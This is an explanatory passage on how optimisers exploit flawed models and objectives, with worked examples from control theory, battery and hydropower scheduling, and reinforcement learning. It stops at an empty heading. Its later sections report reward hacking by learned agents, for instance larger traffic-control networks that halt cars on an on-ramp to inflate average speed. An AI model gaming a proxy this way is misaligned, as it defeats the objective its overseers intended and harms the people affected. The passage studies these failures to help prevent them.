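Each tenfold increase in the number of plans, $n$, adds less to the average gap than the one before. With normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gap can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. But a controller may have an enormous number of plans to choose from. The pump with 288 on-or-off slots has $2^{288}$, so the limit is almost 20 standard deviations, or 100 units in this example. The real gap would be smaller, because similar plans have similar errors.

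Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on decision analysis. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) give a short proof that the average gap is never negative. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde{v}_i$ its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$\tilde{v}_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde{v}_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde{v}_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

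The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than $i'$, and the right one holds because no estimate is higher than that for $i^*$. If the estimates are unbiased, the last term averages zero, so the estimate for $i^*$ is on average at least as high as its true value. The proof doesn't require normal or independent errors.

The options can also be settings of a controller's parameters, rather than items in a list. If an engineer tunes those parameters to get the best score on recorded data, that score will on average be better than the controller's later performance. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) identifies this optimistic bias with the optimiser's curse and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

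### What makes the curse larger or smaller

The gap shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best one is then chosen more often. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values lie equal steps apart. When the true values are equal, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations. With steps of one standard deviation, the best option is chosen 73% of the time and the shortfall is 0.54. With steps of two, it is chosen 92% of the time and the shortfall is 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of an error in their simulation. The original paper gave shortfalls of 0.22 and 0.05 instead of 0.54 and 0.21, and Ben-Haim's notes still reprint the old numbers, so readers may think the gap shrinks faster than it does.

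Errors that all the options share do less harm than independent errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each one's estimate is equally likely to be 10 units too high or too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chosen option's estimate is on average 5 units too high. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the average overestimate is zero. Similarly, a meter that reads high and adds about the same amount to every plan's score doesn't favour any of them.

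Uneven errors are a bigger problem for a controller. Suppose the operators have long used five of the ten settings, so that the model's errors have a standard deviation of only 1 for those five and 10 for the five unfamiliar ones. All ten still deliver 100. An unfamiliar setting will have the highest estimate about 95% of the time, because the estimates vary more there. The search therefore usually picks a setting where the model is poor, even without any information about where those settings are.

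Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. Suppose past experience suggests that the true outputs of such settings vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 5, the same as the model's error. The best guess for any setting is then halfway between its estimate and 100. The highest of ten estimates averages 110.9, but the setting with that estimate delivers 105.4 on average. It is still the right setting to choose, and only its forecast needs correcting.

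If the errors differ between settings, the correction can also change which setting is chosen. With the same expectations, an estimate of 106 with an error of 2 becomes 105.2, but an estimate of 110 with an error of 10 becomes 102. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior probabilities. This is hardest for unfamiliar settings, where the correction matters most.

A forecast can also be wrong without leading to a wrong choice. In the example with ten identical settings, the forecast is off by 7.7 units, but the engineer loses nothing because no other setting would have produced more. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, treats the winner's inflated estimate and the regret from a poor choice as separate targets, and finds that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker cares about.

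### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

The optimiser's curse occurs only if the model is already wrong when the engineer chooses a controller. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that these regulators have no guaranteed stability margins, so a controller can be exactly optimal for a correct model and still fail if the plant later changes very slightly.

In a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, the plant's equations are linear, the cost is a sum of squares, and the disturbances are Gaussian noise. The controller consists of a regulator and a state estimator. The regulator turns the plant's state, such as the position and speed of a cart, into a control action that balances deviations against effort. Sensors rarely measure the whole state, and their readings are noisy, so the estimator runs a copy of the model alongside the plant. When a sensor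 reading differs from the model's prediction, the estimator shifts its estimate of the state by a fixed multiple of the difference.

When a regulator measures the whole state exactly, the loop is known to remain stable as long as the plant responds to the control action with at least half the modelled strength. Engineers had wondered whether a similar guarantee holds when the regulator has to rely on an estimator.

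Doyle's counterexample has two state variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, a control action $u$ and a measurement $y$:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

A dot means the rate of change. The disturbance $w$ has intensity $\sigma$, and the sensor noise $v$ has intensity 1. The controller minimises the long-run average of $q(x_1 + x_2)^2 + u^2$, where $q$ is the weight on deviations. Without control, both states grow without limit.

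The optimal regulator applies $u = -f(\hat{x}_1 + \hat{x}_2)$, where the hats mark estimates. The optimal estimator adds $d(y - \hat{x}_1)$ to the rate of change of both estimates. The two gains are

$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4 + \sigma}.$$

With $q = \sigma = 60$, both gains equal $2 + \sqrt{64} = 10$.

Now suppose that the real actuator delivers $m$ times the action that the model assumes, while the controller stays the same. The loop is stable if every root of the following polynomial has a negative real part:

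$$s^4 + 16s^3 + 66s^2 + (200m - 184)s + (101 - 100m).$$

Stability requires every coefficient to be positive. The coefficient of $s$ is positive only if $m$ is above 0.92, and the constant term only if $m$ is below 1.01. Positive coefficients don't guarantee stability for a polynomial of this degree, and the full test (the Routh–Hurwitz criterion) raises the lower limit to about 0.93. An actuator 2% stronger than the model assumes would make the loop unstable. If the regulator could measure both states exactly, the same gain of 10 would keep the loop stable for any $m$ above 0.2.

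The upper limit in the general case is $1 + 1/(df)$. Since neither gain can be less than 4, no choice of weights in this example tolerates an actuator more than 6.25% too strong. With $q = \sigma = 9{,}600$, both gains are 98 + 2 = 100, and an excess of 0.01% reaches the upper limit. Raising the weights can make the range as narrow as you like, so there is no general guarantee. Doyle adds that engineers often thought larger assumed disturbances and a smaller penalty on control effort made a design less sensitive, but here they make it more sensitive.

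The objective contains no term for tolerating a wrong model, so the optimiser can reduce the margin without penalty. But one counterexample doesn't show that fragile designs are common. Doyle concludes that designers have to test the margins of each design, and he suggests adding fictitious noise when designing the estimator. In this example, we can keep $q = 60$ but design the estimator as if the disturbance entered only the equation for $x_2$, with an intensity of one million. The loop then tolerates an actuator strength between about 0.27 and 3.1 times the modelled value, but the estimator is no longer optimal for the original model.

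### The simulation lemma

Doyle's counterexample concerns whether a loop is stable. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds the difference between a policy's score in the model and its score in the plant.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a version that nobody can improve without further assumptions. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The highest possible score is therefore $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the model's reward for any state. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest total difference between the model's and the plant's probabilities for the next state. For every policy $\pi$,

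$$|V^\pi_{\text{plant}} - V^\pi_{\text{model}}| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_R = 0$ and $\epsilon_T = 0.02$, the model's rewards are correct and it misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step. The highest possible score is 100, and the bound is 49.7.

A simple machine reaches this bound. It earns 1 point for every step that it runs, and the discount factor is 0.99. The model predicts that it will run forever, for a score of 100. In reality, it has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently at each step. The model's one-step predictions are therefore right 99% of the time, but the real score is $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99)$, or about 50.3.

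The loss from choosing a policy with the model can be up to twice the bound, because the model's estimate might be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one. In this example, twice the bound is 99.5 points out of 100, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. It becomes useful only if the model is much more accurate or the controller plans over a shorter horizon.

The lemma also assumes that the error limits hold in every state, including states that the plant has never visited. Past data from cautious operators can't establish that. The lemma compares scores only on the stated objective, so if an engineer leaves pump A's wear out of that objective, the optimiser overloads the pump even when the model is perfect and the bound is zero.

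### Fragility and model exploitation

An optimised controller can be fragile, working well if the model is right and badly if the plant differs a little. A separate problem, easily confused with fragility, is that a search can select for model error by favouring plans that look good because the model is wrong about them. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call this model exploitation. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls it "planner overfitting".

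Doyle's result supports only the claim about fragility. The model in his example is exactly right when the engineer designs the controller, so the optimiser has no model error to exploit. The loop fails because the plant changes later, whether the actuator becomes too strong or too weak.

The optimiser's curse supports the claim about model exploitation, at least in a statistical form. The winner among the ten settings isn't fragile, since it reliably delivers 100. But selection alone makes its estimate 7.7 units too high on average, while the estimate for a setting picked at random is right on average.

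The simulation lemma bounds the gap between model and plant for every policy, whether or not an optimiser chose it. A large bound is no evidence that any search will find a policy with a gap that large, so the lemma doesn't establish either claim.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when a search can exploit a model. It adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy, replacing the two rewards with a plant and its model. The model is exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the plant.

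Its main theorem covers, among others, the set of all policies that may choose actions at random. For this set, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the plant does, or the plant or the model gives them all the same score. The same holds for nearly optimal policies alone.

Skalse and colleagues stated a theorem that any finite list of policies allows some useful unhackable reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects it by adding a condition that excludes, for instance, a list of only two policies. The corrected conditions guarantee such a reward, but they don't guarantee a useful unexploitable model.

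This definition is as strict as the definition of hackability, so the theorem proves only that opportunities for exploitation exist. Showing that a search exploits them requires other evidence.

A relaxed version ignores small reversals. It counts a pair only if the plant prefers one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ and the model prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in one step. No such pair exists if the effective planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

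$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the most that one step can earn, the safe horizon is 11 steps. The machine in the simulation-lemma example had the same 1% error but a horizon of 100 steps, and at that length the formula rules out only reversals larger than 49.7 points.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a case where exploitation seems not to have happened. Its controller plans with a learned model, and on a two-link pendulum swing-up task, the predicted and actual scores differed very little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the planning horizon was short enough, and that replanning at every step may have helped compensate for the model's errors. This is only one task, and the paper warns that models of other tasks might be less accurate.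 Still, it shows that planning with an imperfect model needn't produce a large gap between predicted and actual scores, even though agents have exploited learned models elsewhere.

An engineer can measure fragility by keeping the controller fixed and varying the plant, as Doyle did with the actuator's strength. To detect model exploitation, the engineer can compare the gap between predicted and actual scores for the plan the optimiser chose with the gap for other plans, such as the operators' usual one. If the gap is the same for all of them, the optimiser isn't selecting for the model's errors. The distinction matters when choosing a repair, because a penalty on plans where the model is uncertain may counter exploitation but wouldn't help Doyle's controller, whose model contained no uncertainty about the actuator.

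An omitted limit can also appear as model error. If the model of the two-pump station predicts that pump A will deliver 100 cubic metres an hour indefinitely, when it would soon fail, an engineer could say either that the safety limit is missing or that the model is wrong above 60. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward would reverse it too, even with a perfect model. The converse fails, because a reward can be wrong in situations where every model gives the same ranking. Better measurements of the pump would correct the model's prediction about pump A, but they wouldn't add the cost of wear to an objective that counts only electricity.

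## Plans computed by exact solvers from incomplete models

Energy companies schedule batteries and hydropower plants with solvers that can prove a plan optimal, meaning that no permitted plan scores better. If such a plan is absurd, the error must be in the model or the objective.

### Batteries that charge and discharge at once

Suppose a battery can charge or discharge at up to 10 MW and loses 10% of the energy each way. The battery is full, and the price of electricity is −$50 per MWh, so the grid pays anyone who takes power from it. Nearly 10% of prices in Texas's real-time market were negative in February 2022, according to a figure cited in *Sufficient Conditions for the Exact Relaxation of Complementarity Constraints for Storages* (2023).

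A full battery has no room for more energy, so it should stand idle and earn nothing. But a common linear model gives a different answer. It calculates the energy in the battery, $s_t$, from the charging power $p^C_t$ and the discharging power $p^D_t$. With one-hour steps,

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + 0.9\,p^C_t - \frac{p^D_t}{0.9}.$$

Charging at 10 MW adds 9 MWh to the battery in an hour, and discharging at 8.1 MW removes 8.1/0.9 = 9 MWh. If the battery does both at once, its charge level stays constant and the plan stays within every limit in the model. The battery draws a net 1.9 MW from the grid, all of which turns into heat, and earns $95 an hour. The real battery can't do this because it can't charge and discharge at the same time.

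The missing constraint is $p^C_t \, p^D_t = 0$. Prat, Lusby and Pinson (2025), in *Sufficient A Priori Conditions for the Linear Relaxation*, prove when leaving it out matters. Take an hour with a negative price $C$ and a plan that charges at less than full power. Now discharge an extra $d$ megawatts and charge an extra $d/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the round-trip efficiency, here 0.81. The charge level doesn't change, but the hour's profit rises by

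$$C\,d\left(1 - \frac{1}{\eta}\right),$$

which is positive because $C$ and the bracket are both negative. With $d = 8.1$ and $C = -50$, it comes to $95. A similar argument covers plans that discharge at less than full power. At a negative price, every optimal plan in the linear model therefore charges and discharges at once, unless the battery's level is already rising or falling as fast as it can. At a positive price the extra losses cost money, so the optimiser avoids them without being told to.

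Wasting energy can also lower a plan's cost where there is no market price. *Tight MIP Formulations for Optimal Operation and Investment of Storage Including Reserves* (Elgersma, Morales-España and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two generators and a storage unit must meet a demand of 10 MW in one hour and 36 MW in the next. The cheap generator can raise its output by only 15 MW an hour, so running it higher in the first hour lets it produce more in the second. In the linear plan, the storage unit charges at 5.8 MW and discharges at 2.0 MW during the first hour, which wastes enough energy for the cheap generator to run at 13.8 MW and then reach 28.8 MW. This plan costs $130.30. If the storage unit cannot charge and discharge at the same time, the expensive generator must also run in the second hour and the cost is $173.20. The linear plan therefore understates the true cost by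 about a quarter.

*Battery Optimization for Power Systems* (Elsaadany and Almassalkhi, 2023) describes what happens when such a plan is carried out. The battery can follow only the net command, which in the first example is to charge at 1.9 MW. If it had room, its stored energy would rise by 1.71 MWh an hour, although the model predicts no change. It would fill up sooner than planned, and its controls would then stop the charging. The battery in the example is full from the start, so the plan does not yield the $95.

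### The cost of forbidding it

The usual remedy adds a variable $u_t$ that must be either 0 or 1:

$$p^C_t \le 10\,u_t, \qquad p^D_t \le 10\,(1 - u_t), \qquad u_t \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The battery can charge only when $u_t = 1$ and discharge only when $u_t = 0$. Considering that hour alone, the best plan for the full battery is then to do nothing.

The constraint works only if the solver treats $u_t$ as a whole number. If $u_t$ can be a fraction, a value of 0.55 lets the battery charge at 5.5 MW and discharge at 4.5 MW, which still earns $50. A battery that can switch modes within the hour could actually earn this money by discharging for 27 minutes and recharging for 33, so whether that part of the profit is false depends on the hardware.

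Whole-number variables make the problem much harder. One battery has $2^{24}$ possible patterns of charging and discharging over 24 hours, or about 17 million, and a second battery multiplies that by another 17 million. Solvers can rule out most patterns without trying them, but Elgersma and colleagues note that the computing time still grows exponentially in the worst case. Planners with large models therefore often drop the whole-number requirement, even though they know it describes a real limit.

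Two other fixes take less computation. Prat and colleagues show that the 0-or-1 variables are needed only in hours with negative prices. Elgersma and colleagues keep the model linear but limit the energy charged in each hour to the room the battery had at the start of that hour, so a full battery can't charge. In the two-hour example, this recovered the correct $173.20 plan. Their proof covers only a single time period, though. When they also required the storage unit to hold spare capacity for emergencies, the linear plan had the right cost but still relied on extra charging in an hour when the unit was discharging.

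The simple linear model is sometimes safe. Prat and colleagues prove that it has a physically possible optimal plan if no price is negative or if the battery has no losses. It can also be safe with negative prices if the battery fills slowly enough to charge at full power throughout each run of them, because burning energy to make room would then gain nothing.

They test this condition on 2023 prices from western Denmark. On 25 March the price was negative for four hours in a row. An empty 1 MWh battery was safe with a 0.27 MW charger, which needs 4.12 hours to fill it, but not with a 0.28 MW charger, which needs 3.97 hours. The error just past the threshold was very small. But the longest negative run that year lasted 32 hours, so a 1 MWh battery would have needed a charger of no more than about 0.035 MW to meet the condition. Batteries that fill in a few hours do not come close to meeting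 it.

These conditions also assume that the prices are known in advance and that the battery is too small to affect them. A grid operator's model calculates the prices as part of the solution, so the operator can't use them to decide beforehand whether the simple model is safe.

### Storage cycling in national energy models

*Renewable energy targets and unintended storage cycling* (Kittel and Schill, 2022) reports the same behaviour in models that choose which power stations a country should build. Governments often set a target for renewable energy, which modellers add as a constraint. Suppose demand in a windy hour is 100 MWh and the wind farms could produce more. Without storage, they supply 100 MWh and waste the rest. If a storage unit with 80% round-trip efficiency charges 10 MWh and discharges 8 MWh in that hour, the wind farms can supply 102 MWh. The extra 2 MWh are lost in storage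 but still count towards the target, and this is cheaper than building another wind farm.

In a model of a power system loosely based on Germany's, with an 80% renewable energy target, carbon dioxide emissions were 25% higher when the target ignored storage losses than when renewables had to cover all of them. They were 6% higher when renewables had to cover only a proportionate share of the losses. Storage cycling doesn't explain all of the difference, because the looser targets also require less renewable energy.

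Many energy models can produce this error, but it is hard to tell how many published plans contain it or how many of those errors went unnoticed. *Reducing energy system model distortions from unintended storage cycling through variable costs* (Parzen, Kittel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the effect has appeared in 12 of 18 established energy models, based on Kittel and Schill's review. Much of that evidence came from personal communication with developers, who could report only what they had noticed. Kittel and Schill suspect that modellers often miss or ignore the problem, but they don't claim that it is widespread in the studies that use these models.

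Parzen and colleagues also studied a model without a renewable target, where running wind farms and storage cost nothing. Wasting energy in storage then scored the same as switching off wind turbines, so the solver could return either plan. Because the wasteful plan doesn't score better, this isn't gaming in the usual sense, but it still distorted the results, changing the apparent use of storage by up to 23%.

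A running cost of €1 per MWh removed nearly all of the cycling at the solver's default accuracy, without noticeably changing the planned construction. At a looser accuracy setting, the cost had to be €100, which is implausibly high. Parzen and colleagues point out that a 0-or-1 variable for each storage unit wouldn't fully solve the problem, because one region can charge its storage while another discharges.

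### Reservoirs emptied at the end of the plan

Suppose a hydropower company plans one week at a time and has enough water to generate 100 MWh. Electricity sells for $40 per MWh this week and will sell for $60 next week. The objective includes only this week's revenue, so selling the electricity now scores $4,000 and saving the water scores nothing. The optimal plan therefore empties the reservoir, and the company earns $2,000 less than the $6,000 it would have earned by waiting.

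The solver would have emptied the reservoir at any positive price, even $1 per MWh, because the objective assigns no value to leftover water. Similarly, the optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem reduces every attribute missing from its objective to the minimum.

One remedy is to set the final water level in advance. *Pumped-Storage Hydropower Scheduling* (2026) requires the reservoir to end at its starting level. Parzen and colleagues impose the same rule on storage over a whole year, so that a plan can't reduce costs by using up the energy stored at the start. But if this week's price rose to $90, the hydropower company should sell its water, and the rule would forbid it. Prat and colleagues also warn that requiring a final level can make simultaneous charging and discharging more common in a linear model, so correcting one omission may make another worse.

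A terminal value is more flexible. The company adds $\nu s_T$ to its objective, where $s_T$ is the water left at the end, in MWh, and $\nu$ is the value of each MWh. *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) defines this water value as the estimated net revenue that one more unit of stored water can earn later. With $\nu = 60$, the optimal plan is to save water at a price of $40, because selling would lower the objective by $20 per MWh, and to sell at $90.

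With $\nu$ estimated at only $30, the plan would still empty the reservoir, while an estimate that is too high makes the plan save too much water. *Management strategies for hydropower plants a simple dynamic programming approach* (2023) values missing water at the profit it would earn with the generator at its design speed and no running costs. Since no real operation can earn that much, the optimal strategy always ends with the dam full.

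More careful estimates of the water's value account for where the water is and how much is left. *Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling* (2019) multiplies the energy in the water by the average price, and for water in an upper reservoir it includes the electricity that water can also generate at the lower one. *Large-scale hydropower models in StochasticPrograms.jl* (2021) solves a separate week-long problem to estimate how the value of water depends on the reservoir levels, then uses that estimate to plan the next day.

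Companies can also use a rolling horizon, as in model predictive control, and make a new two-week plan every week. The $60 price is now inside the plan, so the solver saves the water. Each plan still empties the reservoir at the end of its second week, but the company replaces the plan before then. This works only if the plan covers a long enough period. A two-week plan made in summer won't save water for high prices in winter.

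A rolling horizon doesn't correct bad forecasts either. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026), a study of Brazil's power system, analyses an idealised reservoir whose operator expects too much water to flow in. Under the first plan, the operator releases too much water, so the next plan starts with less water in the reservoir. Eventually the operator may have to release less water than an unbiased planner would, and burn more fuel to make up for it. In a dry period, the reservoir might run out before the rains return. The paper presents this as an illustration of the mechanism, not as proof that real systems always behave this way.

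### Battery wear left out of the objective

Using a battery now leaves less of its life for later. Suppose the operator of a 1 MWh battery with the same 10% loss each way buys 1.11 MWh at $40 per MWh and sells 0.9 MWh at $60, making $9.56. If the battery cost $300,000 and lasts for 6,000 full cycles, each cycle uses up $50 of its value. The trade then loses about $40, but a solver whose objective includes only electricity purchases and sales will choose it every time.

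*Impact of Battery Degradation on Market Participation of Utility-Scale Batteries* (2020) schedules the same battery with and without a cost for wear. Without that cost, the schedule uses the battery's full capacity and cycles it deeply to profit from price differences. With it, the schedule includes only 12 MWh of purchases, because most of the trades would earn less than the wear would cost.

Ignoring wear can also reduce profit in the long run. *Dynamic Valuation of Battery Lifetime* (2020) cites a case study in which accounting for wear, by spreading the battery's purchase cost over its use, tripled its lifetime revenue compared with ignoring wear. The present value of that revenue was still only about $200 per kWh of capacity, which did not cover the battery pack's cost of $300 per kWh.

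Some engineers represent battery wear by limiting the number of cycles per day, but *Factoring the Cycle Aging Cost of Batteries Participating in Electricity Markets* (2017) argues for treating it as an operating cost. The battery can then cycle several times on a day with large price swings and stay idle when prices barely change.

A fixed cost per cycle misses some of the damage, though. *Unlocking Extra Value from Grid Batteries Using Advanced Models* (2020) uses data in which a full cycle reduces capacity by 0.0067% and an hour of rest at full charge reduces it by 0.00042%, so about 16 hours at full charge does as much harm as one full cycle. A cost on cycling alone does not discourage leaving the battery full. With a detailed model of wear, the battery lost 1.7% of its capacity in a year. That was about a third less than with a simpler model that used a fixed cost per cycle and limits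 on power and charge level (implying a loss of roughly 2.5%), and 90% less than with no wear cost (roughly 17%).

Even a perfect physical model of wear doesn't determine what price to put on it. Howey (2024), in *Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging*, argues that the right price is the future revenue the battery gives up, which may differ from its purchase cost divided by its expected use. If the battery in the example would fail from old age before completing 6,000 cycles, charging $50 per cycle would leave it idle too often. If unusually profitable trades lie ahead, $50 may be too little. Howey finds that a poorly chosen depreciation cost can reduce overall profit by 30–50% compared with the best case.

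## Simulation experiments that measure both the proxy and the intended objective

A solver can prove that a battery schedule is optimal under its model, but such proofs are rarely available for policies learned by trial and error. Researchers therefore study learned controllers by training an agent in a simulator on a proxy objective, then scoring the finished policy on an intended objective that the agent never received. They can repeat this with weaker and stronger agents to test whether extra capability improves or worsens the intended outcome.

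The two-pump station shows how it could do either. Suppose again that the objective counts the pumping bill but not the wear on pump A, and that a crude controller can run pump A only at 50 or 60 cubic metres an hour. It picks 60, which is also the best plan when wear is counted, at a full cost of $270 an hour. A more capable controller, which can pick any flow, picks 100. This lowers the bill by another $40 but raises the full cost to $283.33.

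Let $\Pi_k$ be the set of policies that an agent of capability $k$ can find, and let $\pi_k$ be the one with the highest proxy score. If a stronger agent can find every policy that a weaker one can, $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_k)$ never falls as $k$ grows, but $J_{\text{true}}(\pi_k)$ may rise, fall, or rise and then fall.

Researchers need to measure both the proxy and the intended objective because bad behaviour alone doesn't prove that the proxy was wrong. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a paper on teaching reinforcement learning, describes an agent in a small world with pits. When falling into a pit earned 20 points, heading for the nearest pit was the best policy under the written reward, and the agent learned it in all ten runs. If the reward is below about 7.8 points, that policy is no longer the best, so an agent that follows it has learned badly. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, and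 the paper's authors at first mistook bad learning for reward hacking.

In a world that small, a computer can calculate the best policy and compare the agent's policy with it. This usually isn't possible in a realistic simulator, but if stronger agents score higher on the proxy and lower on the intended objective, a failure to learn is unlikely to explain the lower scores.

### Four simulators and nine proxies

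Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran this experiment in four simulators:

- **Traffic.** Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can but brake when they get too close to the car ahead. The agent sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars. It receives the position and speed of each of these cars and of the cars directly in front of and behind it.
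- **Epidemic control.** The agent manages COVID-19 in a simulated population that uses data from Austin, Texas. Each day it receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and it can tighten, loosen or keep the current level of social distancing. There are five levels.
- **Insulin dosing.** Every five minutes, the agent chooses a dose for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, using the last four hours of glucose readings and doses.
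- ***Riverraid*.** In this Atari game, the agent flies a plane along a river and scores points by destroying enemies.

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for these simulators and sorted them into three types. A misweighted proxy includes the right concerns but gives one too much or too little weight. A proxy with an ontological error measures a concept wrongly, such as by using average speed to represent congestion. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing in too few places or over too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

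| Simulator | Type of error | Proxy | Did larger networks do worse on the intended objective? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Uses speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
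| Epidemic | Misweighting | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Misweighting | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Ontological | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Ontological | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

More capable agents therefore did worse on the intended objective in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five the change was abrupt. Ontological errors did harm in three of four cases and misweighting in one of four, but these numbers are too small to support a general rule. The epidemic proxy that ignores political cost is the closest to the omissions discussed so far, because it leaves a whole cost out of the objective.

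### What counts as a more capable agent

Pan and colleagues define an agent's optimisation power as the range of policies it can effectively search. They mainly varied it by changing the size of the agent's neural network. The largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator. The five-out-of-nine count comes from these comparisons.

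Pan and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks don't always make more capable agents, so they also tested three other factors, each in one simulator. In *Riverraid*, they varied the training time. The proxy and intended scores moved together at first, but further training raised the proxy score and lowered the intended one. In the traffic simulator, they rounded the agent's chosen accelerations to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy score stayed roughly constant and the intended score fell. In the epidemic simulator, they gave the agent better information by testing more of the population at random. The proxy score showed no clear trend, and the intended score fell slightly.

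The results for finer control and better information are weaker evidence of gaming, because the stronger agents gained little or nothing on the proxy. A proxy can give nearly the same score to good and bad policies. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), for example, two hand-written policies scored 24.0 and 23.9 on the proxy but 0.0 and 3.6 on the intended reward. When proxy scores are this close, details of training that have little to do with capability may determine which policy an agent learns.

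### The on-ramp case

The clearest failure occurred in a traffic simulation of cars joining a motorway from an on-ramp. The intended objective was to minimise average commute time, and the proxy was to maximise the average speed of all cars.

When an autonomous car merges onto the motorway, the drivers behind it have to brake to make room, which lowers the average speed. Agents with small networks merged anyway, slowing the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, and because they greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, the average speed rose. The average commute time also rose, because the people in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

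It may seem odd that speed and commute time could both rise, so suppose there are 20 cars on a one-kilometre stretch of motorway and one autonomous car on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 cars travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. The average speed rises from 20 to $20 \times 25 / 21 = 23.8$ metres per second. But if the stopped car has waited 300 seconds by the end of the run, the average commute is

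$$\frac{20 \times 40 + 300}{21} = 52.4 \text{ seconds}.$$

After an hour's wait, the average delay would be 210 seconds, while the average speed would still be 23.8. The delay keeps growing for as long as a car is blocked, but a stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, so the proxy's penalty for blocking it is capped.

Data on past human driving wouldn't reveal this flaw in the proxy. *Correlated Proxies*, which uses the same simulator, points out that human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, and that when cars drive as people do, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes.

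### Why abrupt changes matter

Pan and colleagues call the abrupt changes phase transitions. When the agent's capability passes some threshold, it switches from acceptable behaviour to a different strategy, and the proxy score rises quickly while the intended score falls quickly. An engineer who extrapolated from tests of several small networks in the on-ramp simulation would have had little warning of what a larger network would do.

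The critical size also varied between tasks. Pan and colleagues' example of acceptable behaviour in the on-ramp case came from a network with a single hidden layer of four units. Their acceptable example for a misweighted proxy on the same road came from a network with two layers of 96 units. A network small enough to be safe for one objective may therefore be too large for another.

Insulin dosing was the only one of the five failures without an abrupt change, possibly because a dose can increase a little at a time, whereas a car either merges or doesn't.

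### Epidemics and insulin

In the epidemic simulator, the proxy used infections and the severity of restrictions as measures of harm to health and the economy. The intended objective also included political harm. The larger network tightened restrictions sooner than the smaller one, before many patients needed intensive care. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so it did well on everything the proxy measured. Pan and colleagues count it as a failure because strict rules without visible signs of infection may provoke public unrest.

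In the insulin simulation, the proxy was a medical measure of the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The intended objective was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money, including insulin and hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk further but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units. By their calculation, treatment by the larger networks still cost more overall.

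Many people would prefer the larger network's behaviour in both cases. An early lockdown that keeps hospitals empty may be worth some unrest, and a patient who can afford insulin would choose lower risk. These results are failures only relative to the objective Pan and colleagues chose as the intended one. The on-ramp result is harder to dispute because hardly anyone would want a traffic system that leaves some people stuck forever.

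### Where the count is less clear

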